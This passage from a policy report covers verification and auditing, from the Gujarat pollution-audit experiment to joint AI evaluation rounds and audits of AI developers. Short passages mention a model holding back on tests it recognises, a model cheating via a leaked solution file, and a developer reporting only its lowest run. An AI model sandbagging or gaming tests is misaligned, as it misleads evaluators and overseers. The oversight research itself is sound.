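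Automation protects readings as they are sent to Beijing, but people can still tamper with the air that enters the monitor. In 2016 officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton into the intakes of monitors. In Linfen, people working for the local environmental chief blocked the intakes of six stations or sprayed water near them about 100 times in 2017 and 2018. Courts convicted those involved in both cities. This kind of cheating requires repeated visits to the station, so it has more witnesses than changing a number in an office.

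### One study or a permanent network

The West Virginia study was cheap because the cars were still there to test. By contrast, if nobody had sampled the atmosphere in 2010, scientists in 2018 would have had no baseline to show that the decline of CFC-11 had slowed.

The Ozone Secretariat's *Updates to the cost estimates associated with enhancing regional atmospheric monitoring* (2025) puts the cost of a new station that measures the air every two hours at $1.08 million to $2.44 million over five years. That includes $400,000 to $500,000 for the main instrument and $50,000 to $370,000 for a 30-meter tower. The plan begins with more than two years of sampling by hand to check that the site is suitable. A station where staff fill a flask each day and send it to a laboratory costs $0.55 million to $1.43 million. Adding five to ten stations of both kinds would cost $5.2 million to $25.1 million,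 including management.

Even the cheapest station that measures every two hours costs as much as about 20 studies like the one in West Virginia. But the $50,000 spent on that study paid only for the first warning about three cars, not for the regulators' later work. The study also answered a question that somebody had already thought to ask, whereas a network can detect a violation that nobody suspects and show whether it stops. A network can also measure many gases with the same instruments. The expense continues after five years, however, and NOAA scientists warn that maintaining the quality of a large network has proved harder than setting it up.

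The treaty's members have moved slowly to fill the gaps. By July 2026 their advisers had picked ten locations and given priority to five, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Enhancing the regional atmospheric monitoring of substances controlled by the Montreal Protocol* (2026). Brazil, South Africa and Vietnam were interested in discussing stations, and the treaty's main fund had agreed to support pilot projects. But the Ozone Secretariat reports that at their meeting in Kigali that November, the members could not agree on matters such as the operating arrangements for host countries, and adopted no decision on monitoring.

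The station on Jeju Island could monitor eastern China without China's consent because it is in South Korea. Many of the proposed stations would mainly monitor the country that hosts them, so a government would have to help collect evidence that might later be used against it.

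## Choosing, paying and penalising the checkers

Few regimes can rely on outsiders like the West Virginia team that drove the Volkswagens. Most depend on paid auditors and laboratories that may themselves gain from a false report. A regime therefore has to make honest reporting more profitable than false reporting for these checkers as well as for the firms they check.

### When honesty pays

Suppose a company gains $1 million if it falsifies a report and nobody notices, and loses $9 million if somebody catches it. Call the gain g, the loss F and the chance of detection p. On average, falsifying earns the company:

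(1 − p)g − pF

This is negative, so honesty pays, when:

p > g / (g + F)

Here the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10 percent. A regulator could reach it by rechecking one report in ten at random, provided it recognizes every false report it rechecks. If it recognizes only half of them, it has to recheck one in five.

The chance of detection needed to deter misreporting rises quickly when penalties are rare. If the regulator penalizes only one in five of the companies it catches and lets the others keep their gains, that chance has to exceed 50 percent. If it penalizes one in ten, even a company that is certain to be caught breaks even by misreporting, and if it penalizes fewer, no amount of checking will deter the company. Small penalties, such as Spain's fine for false deficit figures, also raise the threshold. If the loss is $90,000 instead of $9 million, the threshold is 92 percent even when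 every company caught is penalized.

A regulator can save only so much money by checking less often and imposing larger penalties, because the law limits penalties and a company cannot pay more than it owns. In theory, a 0.1 percent chance of detection would be enough to deter cheating if being caught meant a loss of $999 million. Rare checks are also easier to corrupt, according to *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a report on two experiments in the Indian state of Gujarat. An auditor whose future depends on a single recheck has only one person to bribe and a strong reason to do it.

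One of the two experiments increased inspections while costly penalties stayed rare. The Gujarat Pollution Control Board, which regulates about 20,000 plants, arranged extra inspections for about 480 plants chosen at random. These plants averaged 3.1 inspections a year, compared with 1.4 for a control group. The board cited them for violations more than twice as often as the control group, but cut off their water or electricity no more often. Their pollution fell by 0.1 standard deviations, which could be due to chance.

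In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo and colleagues suggest that the extra inspections did little because they were random. The board normally concentrates on the plants it expects to be dirtiest, and may visit them ten times a year. The researchers estimate that inspections of plants the board chooses reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. That estimate comes from a simulation, but it fits the deterrence condition, because an inspection matters most where a penalty is likely to follow.

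### Audits that cost less than the measurements

The other experiment tested the auditors. In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each of the smaller plants in this group chose and paid a certified private firm, which was supposed to visit in three seasons, measure the wastewater and chimney gases, and report to the board. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the board could decertify auditors for inaccurate reports.

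Audit prices were low enough to suggest that many auditors were not taking all the measurements. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, and that some reports sold for as little as 10,000 rupees. A proper audit of a textile plant, by far the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees ($800). Many of the auditors with the best reputations said they had scaled back or closed their auditing businesses because they could not produce accurate reports at a profit.

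With the board's cooperation, the researchers tested a different system in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly placed 233 plants in the new system and left 240 in the old one. The new system differed in four ways:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- A central pool, which the researchers had raised money for, paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees ($900), enough for a proper audit and a small profit.
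- Engineering colleges backchecked a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would choose.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

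Near the end of the second year, the colleges also backchecked plants in the old system without warning the auditors, so the researchers could compare both groups with independent measurements.

### What the backchecks found

Under the old system, 29 percent of audit readings falsely showed pollution below the legal limit. The pattern was clearest for the soot and dust in boiler smoke, where auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit and the backchecks showed that 59 percent did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings lay between 75 and 100 percent of the limit.

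A plant could honestly produce a reading just below the limit by cleaning its smoke only enough to comply. If many plants had done so, the backchecks would have clustered there too, but only 19 percent of them did. Many auditors had evidently invented figures that were low enough to comply but not so low that they would attract attention.

| Result | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely shown as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
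| Auditors' soot and dust readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Backcheck soot and dust readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Average gap between audit and backcheck, in standard deviations | −0.30 | −0.09 |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent, but auditors still reported far more soot and dust readings just below the limit than the backchecks found.

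About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants in both groups and found it was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the new system. The 95 percent range runs from about 0.02 to 0.41, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The estimate also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the old system. When the researchers capped the highest 1 percent of readings, the difference shrank to 0.11. They argue that the extreme readings were genuine because those plants had a record of violations.

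Almost all the improvement came from wastewater and from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Average organic pollution in wastewater fell from about 300 milligrams per liter to about 150, but the limit for plants that discharged without further treatment was 30.

The dirtiest plants probably responded most because the board penalised them most often. When its inspectors found a plant at less than 1.5 times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities less than 10 percent of the time, so a plant slightly over the limit risked little from an honest audit. For readings more than ten times the limit, the board took one of these steps more than 70 percent of the time.

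### Which change made auditors more honest?

The experiment cannot separate the effects of the four changes, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Testing each change separately would have required many more plants. Duflo and colleagues doubt that some of the changes would work alone. Without backchecks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still invent the readings. If plants chose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would still win business. An auditor assigned at random could not afford to measure properly for a fee of 24,000 rupees.

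Some auditing firms worked in both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second, so the researchers could compare the same firm's reports under different rules. A firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance under the new system. The improvement therefore did not come only from attracting more honest firms. Nor did it come from the extra income, which a firm could have spent on better work for all its clients. The firms evidently knew how to measure pollution, so more training would not have solved the problem.

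This comparison is weaker when it takes the plants' true pollution into account. The same firms' readings were still 0.15 standard deviations closer to the backchecks under the new system, but there were so few matched readings that the difference could be due to chance.

Some evidence suggests that pay for accuracy helped. When this pay began, reported pollution in the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old one. But it began for every auditor in the new system at once, so the rise may have had another cause. For example, the researchers had also shown auditors how they would have scored in the first year.

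Pay for accuracy is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The researchers estimated that taking and analyzing the samples cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more per plant than inventing the results. Dropping from the highest pay band to the lowest reduced the fee by only 17,500 rupees, so an auditor who cared only about that year's income would still have cheated. Reported pollution was already higher under the new system in the first year, when all auditors received the same fee. Auditors may have feared losing their place in the scheme, or their certificates, if the backchecks exposed them.

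### Beyond two years and two cities

The result is most likely to hold where a second party can cheaply repeat the measurement and somebody acts on what it shows. In Gujarat, a backchecker could return to the same chimney a few days later, and the board had cut off utilities at about 10 percent of the plants in the year before the study. If a regulator never penalizes anyone, honest audits would improve its information but give plants little reason to change.

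The auditors in the study were small private firms. Larger plants had to use engineering colleges or similar institutions, which may care more about their reputations and need the business less. Backcheckers and auditors might start to collude if a scheme ran for longer than two years. About 30 percent of the plants in both groups submitted no report, and changing the auditors' pay could not fix that.

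The researchers estimated that the new system cost about $580 more per plant a year, with $400 going to proper measurements and $180 to backchecks. They tentatively valued the reduction in pollution at roughly $7,300 per plant, based on pollution charges in China and Colombia.

Gujarat adopted the main changes in 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random and plants pay a fixed fee, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the research network behind the experiment. 3ie, which funded the experiment, says the revised scheme also includes rechecks by academic auditors.

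Nobody has repeated the experiment's comparison since then. India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), later examined 26 audit reports from 2017 to 2019. In *Other important issues*, a chapter of its 2022 report on air pollution in Gujarat, CAG notes that some of the auditors' data did not match the board's own inspections or the plants' continuous monitors. The mismatch alone does not show which figures were wrong, and CAG's sample, unlike the experiment's, included refineries and power stations. The state had also abolished 223 of the board's posts in 2018, leaving fewer people to follow up such discrepancies.

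### Who appoints and who pays

Under Gujarat's old system, the plant could replace an auditor who reported a violation. A new regime can remove this power without paying the whole bill itself. The regulator can charge every plant a fee, put the money in a common fund, and assign and pay the auditors from it. The plants still bear the cost, but none can withhold payment from an auditor whose result it dislikes. (An AI developer that hires its own evaluator has the same power as the plants had.)

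Credit rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, offer a test of who should pay. Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors for its ratings until 1974, when it began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Moody's had made the same switch four years earlier. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while only Moody's charged issuers, then rose to match after S&P switched. A general improvement in companies' finances is unlikely to explain the rise, because both agencies were rating the same bonds. The rise was limited to bonds where S&P had more reason to please the issuer, such as those likely to bring in high fees.

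Jiang and colleagues show that payment affects ratings, but not that the higher ratings were less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that agencies paid by issuers became relatively better at predicting defaults after the switch. S&P may previously have been too harsh, or issuers may have given more information to an agency they were paying. The Gujarat study could settle the question of accuracy for pollution because it had backchecks.

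Charging the users of a report can create a different bias. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) summarizes preliminary evidence that raters lean toward the position their investor client already holds. An investor who owns a bond, for example, would want it rated highly. Paying checkers a fixed fee from a common fund avoids making either the party being measured or the report's users their client, provided the fund's manager does not also want a particular result.

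India's national audit rules of 2025 provide for assigning auditors at random, according to Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*. But Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that plants can also hire auditors themselves, and that the rules do not address the conflict of interest that arises from payment. The rules do bar auditors from having other financial ties to the plants they audit, but this would not have helped much in Gujarat, where the audit fee alone was enough to create the conflict.

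### Rotation, liability and publication

Forcing firms to change auditors regularly is a popular remedy. After the American accounting scandals of the early 2000s, three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported it for company audits, but Congress left it out of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Gujarat's three-year limit did not prevent widespread false reporting, probably because plants still chose the next auditor. Rotation works better if somebody else chooses the auditor. Auditors should change less often where the work is complex, since a new financial auditor may need a long time to learn a company's books.

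The threat of liability deters false reports only if someone looks for them and acts on what they find. Gujarat could always decertify dishonest auditors, but before the experiment it gave audit reports little more than a formal review. *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) describes a similar concern that neither penalties nor the risk to their reputation deters rating agencies enough. S&P and Moody's both settled with the US government over inflated ratings of mortgage securities, but only after the financial crisis that those ratings had helped cause. Earlier deterrence requires routine backchecks and a penalty, such as suspension, that a regulator can impose without years of litigation.

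Publication lets people outside the regulator compare an auditor's figures with other evidence. Gujarat does not publish its audit reports, and the 2025 national rules do not require it. None of this evidence tests whether publication makes auditors more honest. The closest evidence comes from the state of Maharashtra, which publishes star ratings of plants' emissions. J-PAL reports that in a pilot, publicly rating a plant made the regulator more likely to take formal action against it. Where full reports contain trade secrets, a regime could still publish each auditor's record in backchecks, so that auditors with poor records lose business.

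### Who checks the checker

Backcheckers need independence too. In Gujarat, the engineering colleges that did the backchecks could not audit the smaller plants themselves, so they were not competing for clients with the audit firms they checked. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act created a separate nonprofit body that decides who may audit companies, investigates auditors and sets fines.

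Backcheckers could be lazy or take bribes, and so could anyone hired to check them. One solution is to test checkers on cases where the regulator already knows the correct answer. The researchers mention a theoretical proposal in which an employer secretly adds $20 to a cash register to see whether the cashier reports a surplus. A disguised proficiency test sample uses the same idea. This would be awkward for factory smoke, because the regulator would have to ask a plant to pollute more. But a regulator could hide a few water samples of known concentration among those a backchecker sends to the laboratory. This would test the laboratory's analysis, but not whether the backchecker had visited the plant.

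## Comparing AI evaluators on the same model

Backchecks worked in Gujarat because two honest, competent teams would get similar readings from the same chimney. Nobody can yet assume that two such teams would get similar results from the same AI model. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, and the evaluators who run it may work for the developer (the company that trains the model) or for an outside body. Until somebody measures how much honest evaluators' results differ, a gap between two results is weak evidence that either is false. A proficiency test for evaluators could measure that difference.

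### What to send around

The organizer of a lead test sends every laboratory the same water. The closest equivalent for AI evaluators is a frozen model, one that the developer has stopped changing. If evaluators receive only the model and a question, such as whether the model can break into a company's network, their answers will depend on which tasks they set, how they instruct the model and how they grade its work. This design comes closest to real evaluation work, but when two answers differ, the organizer cannot tell which of these choices was responsible.

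If the organizer sends every evaluator the same tasks along with the model, any differences in results come from how they run the model or grade its output. If the organizer sends only the tasks and evaluators get the model from different cloud providers, the test also picks up differences between providers. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from an international network of government institutes, warns that the same model can have materially different capabilities depending on who hosts it.

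If evaluators grade the same recorded transcripts instead of running the model again, any differences in their results come from the grading. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) applied four grading methods to the same 2,160 recorded attempts by AI agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps. The benchmark's built-in scoring and an AI model acting as judge gave the same verdict on only 56.2 percent of attempts. The judge gave the same verdict 98.2 percent of the time when it graded an attempt twice, so checking its consistency alone would not have revealed its disagreement with the built-in scoring.

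An organizer can combine these designs by having evaluators run the model and then grade each other's transcripts. If two evaluators give the same transcripts the same grades but report different scores, the difference must come from how they ran the model.

### Three rounds of joint testing

The government institutes' network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

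In the first round, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B, a model whose weights (the numbers it learned in training) anyone can download. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) gives their results on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions. The reading test's F1 score combines the share of the model's answer that is correct with the share of the correct answer that the model included.

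| Institute | GSM8K accuracy (%) | SQuAD2.0 F1 score (%) | Instructions for SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 | Basic, with four examples |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | Basic, no examples |
| United States | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | Detailed, with step-by-step reasoning |

On the math problems, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Their results still differed by up to 6.5 points. They exchanged code and logs, read the transcripts together and found two causes. Their software extracted the model's final answer differently, and they set different limits on the length of its reasoning. A model can solve a problem and still be marked wrong if the limit cuts it off or the software extracts its answer incorrectly.

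The institutes knew each other's results and looked for the cause together, unlike participants in a key comparison. The fault they found was probably real, since all three could inspect the code, but a search that starts from a disagreement will miss any fault the participants share.

On the reading test, the institutes deliberately gave the model different instructions. The American score was 9.4 points above the British one. If the ± figures are standard errors, the uncertainty of that difference is √(0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.5 points, so the difference is about 19 times its uncertainty. The stated uncertainties left out the largest source of variation, the evaluators' own choices. The institutes also reported a range of scores under different instructions, which describes the model's ability better than any single score.

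Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the second round, in February 2025. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australia's Department of Industry, 2025) reports that the round examined whether models that seem safe in English are also safe in other languages. One AI judge and human graders assessed the answers. Because of feedback from that round, Singapore kept the AI judges' verdicts off the human graders' main sheet in the next round, so that the verdicts would not influence the grades.

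The third round, in July 2025, tested agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two strands. In the first, Singapore ran two models on 156 tasks in each of nine languages to see whether they would commit fraud or leak private information. Other institutes translated the tasks and graded the results in their own languages. One model handled 33 to 57 percent of tasks safely, depending on the language, and the other handled 14 to 35 percent safely.

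Different people graded different languages, so a low score in one language could reflect either an unsafe model or a strict grader. Some graders marked every case as pass or fail, while others readily marked cases as impossible to assess. Australia, Japan and South Korea checked Singapore's English grades, which is closer to a real comparison of evaluators. One AI judge disagreed with the human graders on about 23 percent of tasks and the other on about 28 percent, and the judges were usually more lenient. In some cases, an agent started on a malicious request and then paused to ask a question. The human graders failed the agent because it had started, but some AI judges passed it because it hadn't completed the request.

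In the second strand, the United Kingdom, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two other models on hacking exercises, 40 from the Cybench set and 79 from an easier set, Intercode. All three started with the same settings, allowing ten attempts at each exercise and up to 2.5 million tokens (words or pieces of words) per attempt. Each then changed different settings while holding the others constant.

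Most of the changes had little effect. Doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes, and neither rewording the instructions nor removing one of the agent's tools made a significant difference. Instructions had mattered a lot on SQuAD2.0, so evaluators cannot assume that a setting with little effect on one test will have little effect on another.

One model did worse at higher "temperature", a setting that makes a model's output more random. The report's detailed analysis identifies the model as Model E, but its key findings and UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* both name Model F. The measurements support Model E, so somebody probably swapped the labels, a mistake that shows why reports need checking even when institutes have no reason to mislead.

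### What the network and NIST advise

UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out eight points of consensus that the network published in February 2026. Evaluators should decide what they want to learn before they start, and choose whether to measure a model's best performance or its typical performance. They should check transcripts for faults, state uncertainties, and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work. They should report each evaluation separately, make the main findings understandable to non-specialists, and consider different languages and cultures.

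The guide that followed in July is more specific. NAAIMES recommends always using the same grading criteria when comparing models, but allows instructions to vary if the aim is to find the most each model can do. The guide advises evaluators to refine their instructions on 70 to 80 percent of the tasks and use the rest only for the final score, because otherwise they may tune the instructions to the questions they report on. It also advises them to keep full logs and record the model version, provider and settings. The guide does not cover agents in depth, but UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes them as a priority for the next guidance.

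The network left five questions open:

- Does an evaluation need a "risk model", an account of how the ability it measures could lead to harm?
- What should evaluators with limited money and time do first?
- How much should they disclose?
- How flexible should a standard report be?
- How should they test a whole AI product and not just the model inside it?

Disclosure matters most for a proficiency test. The institutes found the GSM8K faults by exchanging code and logs, but logs from a test of bioweapons knowledge could be dangerous. Canada's institute has since proposed withholding such details while being open about aims and methods.

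NIST, the American metrology institute, issued a draft guide in January 2026, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, with voluntary advice on choosing, running and reporting automated benchmark tests. It invited comments until March 31. A separate draft from August helps organizations build evaluations around their own needs, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). Tailored tests may suit each organization better, but they make it harder to compare evaluators.

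### When one evaluator reports 58 percent

Suppose five evaluators each run the same frozen model once on the same 200 tasks and report success rates of 40, 41, 43, 44 and 58 percent. With no independent value available, the organizer takes the median, 43 percent, as the assigned value. The usual binomial formula treats each task as the toss of a weighted coin and gives a standard error of:

√(0.43 × 0.57 / 200) ≈ 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points

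With this expected spread, the last evaluator's z-score is (58 − 43) / 3.5 ≈ 4.3, well above the usual limit of 3. The other four z-scores are between −1 and 1.

The binomial formula assumes that each evaluator drew a fresh set of tasks at random, but all five used the same ones. If the set is easy, all five scores go up together and the differences between them stay the same. Evaluators with identical setups would differ only by chance, on tasks that the model solves on some attempts but not others. Suppose the model always solves 76 of the tasks, never solves 104, and solves each of the other 20 half the time. The number it solves then has a standard deviation of √(20 × 0.25) ≈ 2.2 tasks, or 1.1 percentage points. With that standard deviation, the score of 58 percent is more than 13 standard deviations from the median, and even 40 percent is questionable, with a z-score of −2.7.

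An evaluator who runs each of the 200 tasks ten times makes a different mistake by treating the 2,000 results as independent. The calculated standard error would be 1.1 points, which is too large for the model's score on these 200 tasks, and too small for its score on similar tasks in general, because repeating one task gives no information about others.

| Standard error (percentage points) | One run per task | Ten runs per task |
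|---|---|---|
| Binomial formula | 3.5 | 1.1 |
| Score on these 200 tasks | 1.1 | 0.35 |
| Score on similar tasks in general | 3.5 | 3.3 |

NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* calls the last two quantities benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. Using results from 22 models, NIST shows that the usual formula gives ranges that are much too wide for benchmark accuracy. It proposes a regression model that estimates the difficulty of each question and separates variation between questions from variation between runs. This model requires more assumptions, but an organizer could extend it to estimate each evaluator's effect.

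Luck can affect scores more than it does here. In the July 2025 round, one model solved 39 of the 79 Intercode tasks on some attempts but not others, and the other model did so on 45. If the model had an even chance on 100 of the 200 tasks, luck alone would give its score a standard deviation of 2.5 points. If the evaluators may write their own instructions, the organizer also has to allow for differences between them.

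Holding tasks back for the final score also makes that score less precise. If the evaluators use 150 tasks to refine their instructions and only 50 for the final score, the binomial standard error doubles to 7 points. The z-score for 58 percent then falls to 2.1, which changes its rating from unacceptable to questionable.

A high z-score does not prove that the fifth evaluator did bad work. This evaluator counted 116 successes, 30 more than the median evaluator. If the others grade its transcripts and find only 86, its grading was too generous. If they also find 116, they should check whether the model cheated, for example by finding a solution file left in the test environment. If the successes are genuine, the fifth evaluator got more out of the model, perhaps with better instructions, and the other four underestimated it. Unlike the amount of lead in a chemist's sample, a model's score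 depends partly on the evaluator's skill. Someone who wants to know how dangerous a model could be should pay particular attention to the highest genuine result.

Such comparisons can begin with scores that evaluators have already published. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a flag whenever different parties' scores for the same model and benchmark differ by more than 5 percent of the scale. This rule would have flagged both sets of results from November 2024, although Singapore's correction would have removed the GSM8K flag. The threshold is the same however many tasks a test has, so in small tests it could flag differences due to chance.

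### Why agreement is not enough

Even if all five evaluators had reported 43 percent, faults in their shared tasks could have made that score too low, just as laboratories that share a faulty calibration solution agree on the wrong concentration. The instructions for one Intercode task called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Another task required the agent to download a file that the test environment could not reach, and both models failed all ten times. Seah and colleagues found signs of such faults in 13 percent of one model's failed attempts and 40 percent of the other's, though a more capable model might have worked around many of them.

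Even a task set without errors may not measure how dangerous a model is. Intercode's exercises require the model to find a hidden piece of text. Solving 43 percent of them doesn't establish whether the model could break into a hospital's network, where staff may notice the attack and respond. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes this problem among the weaknesses of current AI risk measurement, noting that tests often fail to capture abstract properties such as a tendency to deceive. Princeton scholars who studied 14 models over more than 500 benchmark runs told NIST that field reports increasingly document a gap between agents' benchmark scores and their performance in real use. If the model recognized the test and held back, it would also mislead all five evaluators in the same way. Finding out whether a score reflects danger requires comparing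 it with evidence from outside the test, such as what people can achieve with the model's help.

### What carries over from laboratories

Most of the procedure for laboratory comparisons can also be used with AI evaluators. An organizer can fix the protocol before anyone has results, collect every score before revealing any, and ask an evaluator with an outlying score to recheck its work without saying whether the score is too high or too low. A full record of settings can partly replace an uncertainty budget. The November 2024 institutes met weekly and fixed their code together, which was good for learning but could not show whether each institute would have got the right answer alone. They suggested registering methods in advance.

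AI evaluation has no good counterpart to the reference value. An organizer can dissolve a known amount of lead in water, but nobody can add a known amount of hacking ability to a model, and no higher-level institute holds a model with a certified score. The remaining option is to use the participants' consensus, which is a weak basis with only five participants. Consensus works better if the protocol fixes the tasks, instructions, limits and grading, because the method then defines the quantity being measured, as it does when laboratories measure how much metal a prescribed treatment leaches out of soil. A round like this can show whether evaluators follow the method, which is useful to a regulator that sets a threshold on one benchmark, but not the most that the model can do.

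If a round tests only grading, experts could agree on the correct verdict for each transcript beforehand. The July 2025 graders' disagreements suggest leaving out or separately scoring borderline cases, such as an agent that sends a patient's personal data to a doctor.

Evaluators can test the same item when a model's weights are open, because every copy is identical. The organizer of a laboratory comparison can't guarantee that for 200 bottles of water. But evaluators usually reach closed models through the developer's servers, so the developer could change the model between one evaluator's test and the next, deliberately or by accident. Outputs can also vary with how a server groups requests, even with the temperature at zero.

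Tasks do not stay stable either, because developers may train later models on published questions. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that NIST has started a program that tests models on unpublished data. NIST calls the data "blind", but only the questions are secret, so in laboratory testing this would still count as an open test. One tester can also keep the questions secret more easily than five evaluators, any of whom could leak them.

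Unlike laboratories, the evaluators in the network's rounds also did not risk losing a certificate or having a public claim of competence suspended. An open letter with more than 100 signatories, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), calls on developers to host several independent evaluation organizations and let them publish how their conclusions differ. This would produce comparisons on the models that matter most. The comparisons would be more informative if each organization recorded its result before seeing the others' and ran at least some of the same tasks.

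### What a round would cost

The network has published the workload of the July 2025 round but not its cost. A full set of hacking exercises had 119 tasks with ten attempts each, or 1,190 attempts. Each attempt was limited to 2.5 million tokens, so a full set used at most about 3 billion tokens for each model and setting. At an assumed price of $2 per million tokens, the computing would cost no more than about $6,000.

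Labor would cost far more. The report lists 70 contributors across the two strands. If each spent two weeks at $3,000 a week, the labor cost $420,000. Much of that went into translating tasks and building tools, so repeating the exercise with the same material would cost less.

A round limited to grading would cost even less. If five evaluators each spent ten minutes on each of 200 transcripts, the grading would take about 167 hours and cost $12,500 at $75 an hour, plus the cost of the experts who set the correct verdicts. A grading round would be a sensible place to start because grading methods can disagree on nearly half of the attempts.

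## Reviewing and inspecting AI developers

Outside evaluators can compare results only on models they can run. Developers usually have their own staff test a new model for dangerous abilities, often before anyone else can use it, and then publish a summary. A reviewer needs the records behind the summary to check it, just as Eurostat needed the Greek hospitals' own survey answers.

### What a reviewer has to see

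Suppose a developer has promised to add safeguards to any model that solves at least 20 percent of a set of 200 hacking tasks. Its safety report gives a model's score as 19 percent, and the developer releases that model without the safeguards.

The reviewer should start with the raw logs, which record what the model wrote and did on each task. They might show that the model used up its token allowance on 30 tasks before finishing. With a larger allowance, it could have solved some of these and scored as high as 34 percent.

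The developer may also have discarded some runs. Suppose the model solves 22 percent of the tasks on average, and its scores on repeated runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. A single run has about a 9 percent chance of scoring below 20 percent. A developer that runs the test ten times has about a 62 percent chance of getting at least one score below 20 percent, and can report that score unaltered.

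A list of all the runs would expose this, but the developer could leave runs off the list, so the reviewer can also check computing records. If the published run used 500 million tokens and the records show 5 billion for the same test, the reviewer can ask what happened to the other nine runs. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call the tracking of computing power "compute accounting" and warn that it is technically difficult and that less thorough audits will probably have to take a company's word for how it used its computers.

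The reviewer also needs to know which version of the model the developer tested. A developer may have saved copies from several stages of training, variants for particular customers, and internal versions with fewer restrictions. Even the same version can behave differently after a change to its standing instructions, filters or tools. The reviewer should also test a version without safeguards, because safeguards may hide abilities that anyone who gets around them could use.

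Staff do not always record the reasons for their decisions, so the reviewer has to interview them. The people who ran the hacking test can explain why they discarded a run, and other staff can say whether the company follows its release rules when a deadline is close.

Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) gives the industry's own account of outside review. The Forum, whose members are AI developers, describes three ways to confirm a developer's results:

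- Replication means running the test again. The Forum recommends it especially for results close to a threshold, such as the 19 percent. It says that replication may need a nearly identical model and full documentation, from the exact prompts to the scoring rules, and that this is often hard to achieve.
- A methodology review asks whether the test measures the right thing. It might find that the hacking tasks test puzzle-solving more than real attacks, but it would not find a software fault that appears only when the test runs.
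- A holistic review examines the reasoning that leads from the test results to the decision to release the model.

Outsiders can also apply methods of their own, or supply expertise that the developer lacks.

The Forum disagrees with Brundage and colleagues mainly about who controls an assessment. In the Forum's account, developers decide when to bring in assessors and how deeply they look, based on what the developers expect to be most useful. Under that arrangement, a developer that has reported the lowest of ten scores would have little reason to ask for replication. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own criteria and widen an audit when they find a problem.

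### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit can support. At higher levels, auditors see more and rely less on the company's statements.

| Level | Time | Main access | What it can miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model through an online connection, with safeguards on or off; some internal documents; interviews with key staff | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed models, any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
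| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's internal workings; samples of training and test logs; computing and incident records; staff across the company | Problems outside the samples, hidden training, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models and training data; any process, decision or relevant employee; continuous monitoring | Tampering with the monitoring itself, collusion, compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
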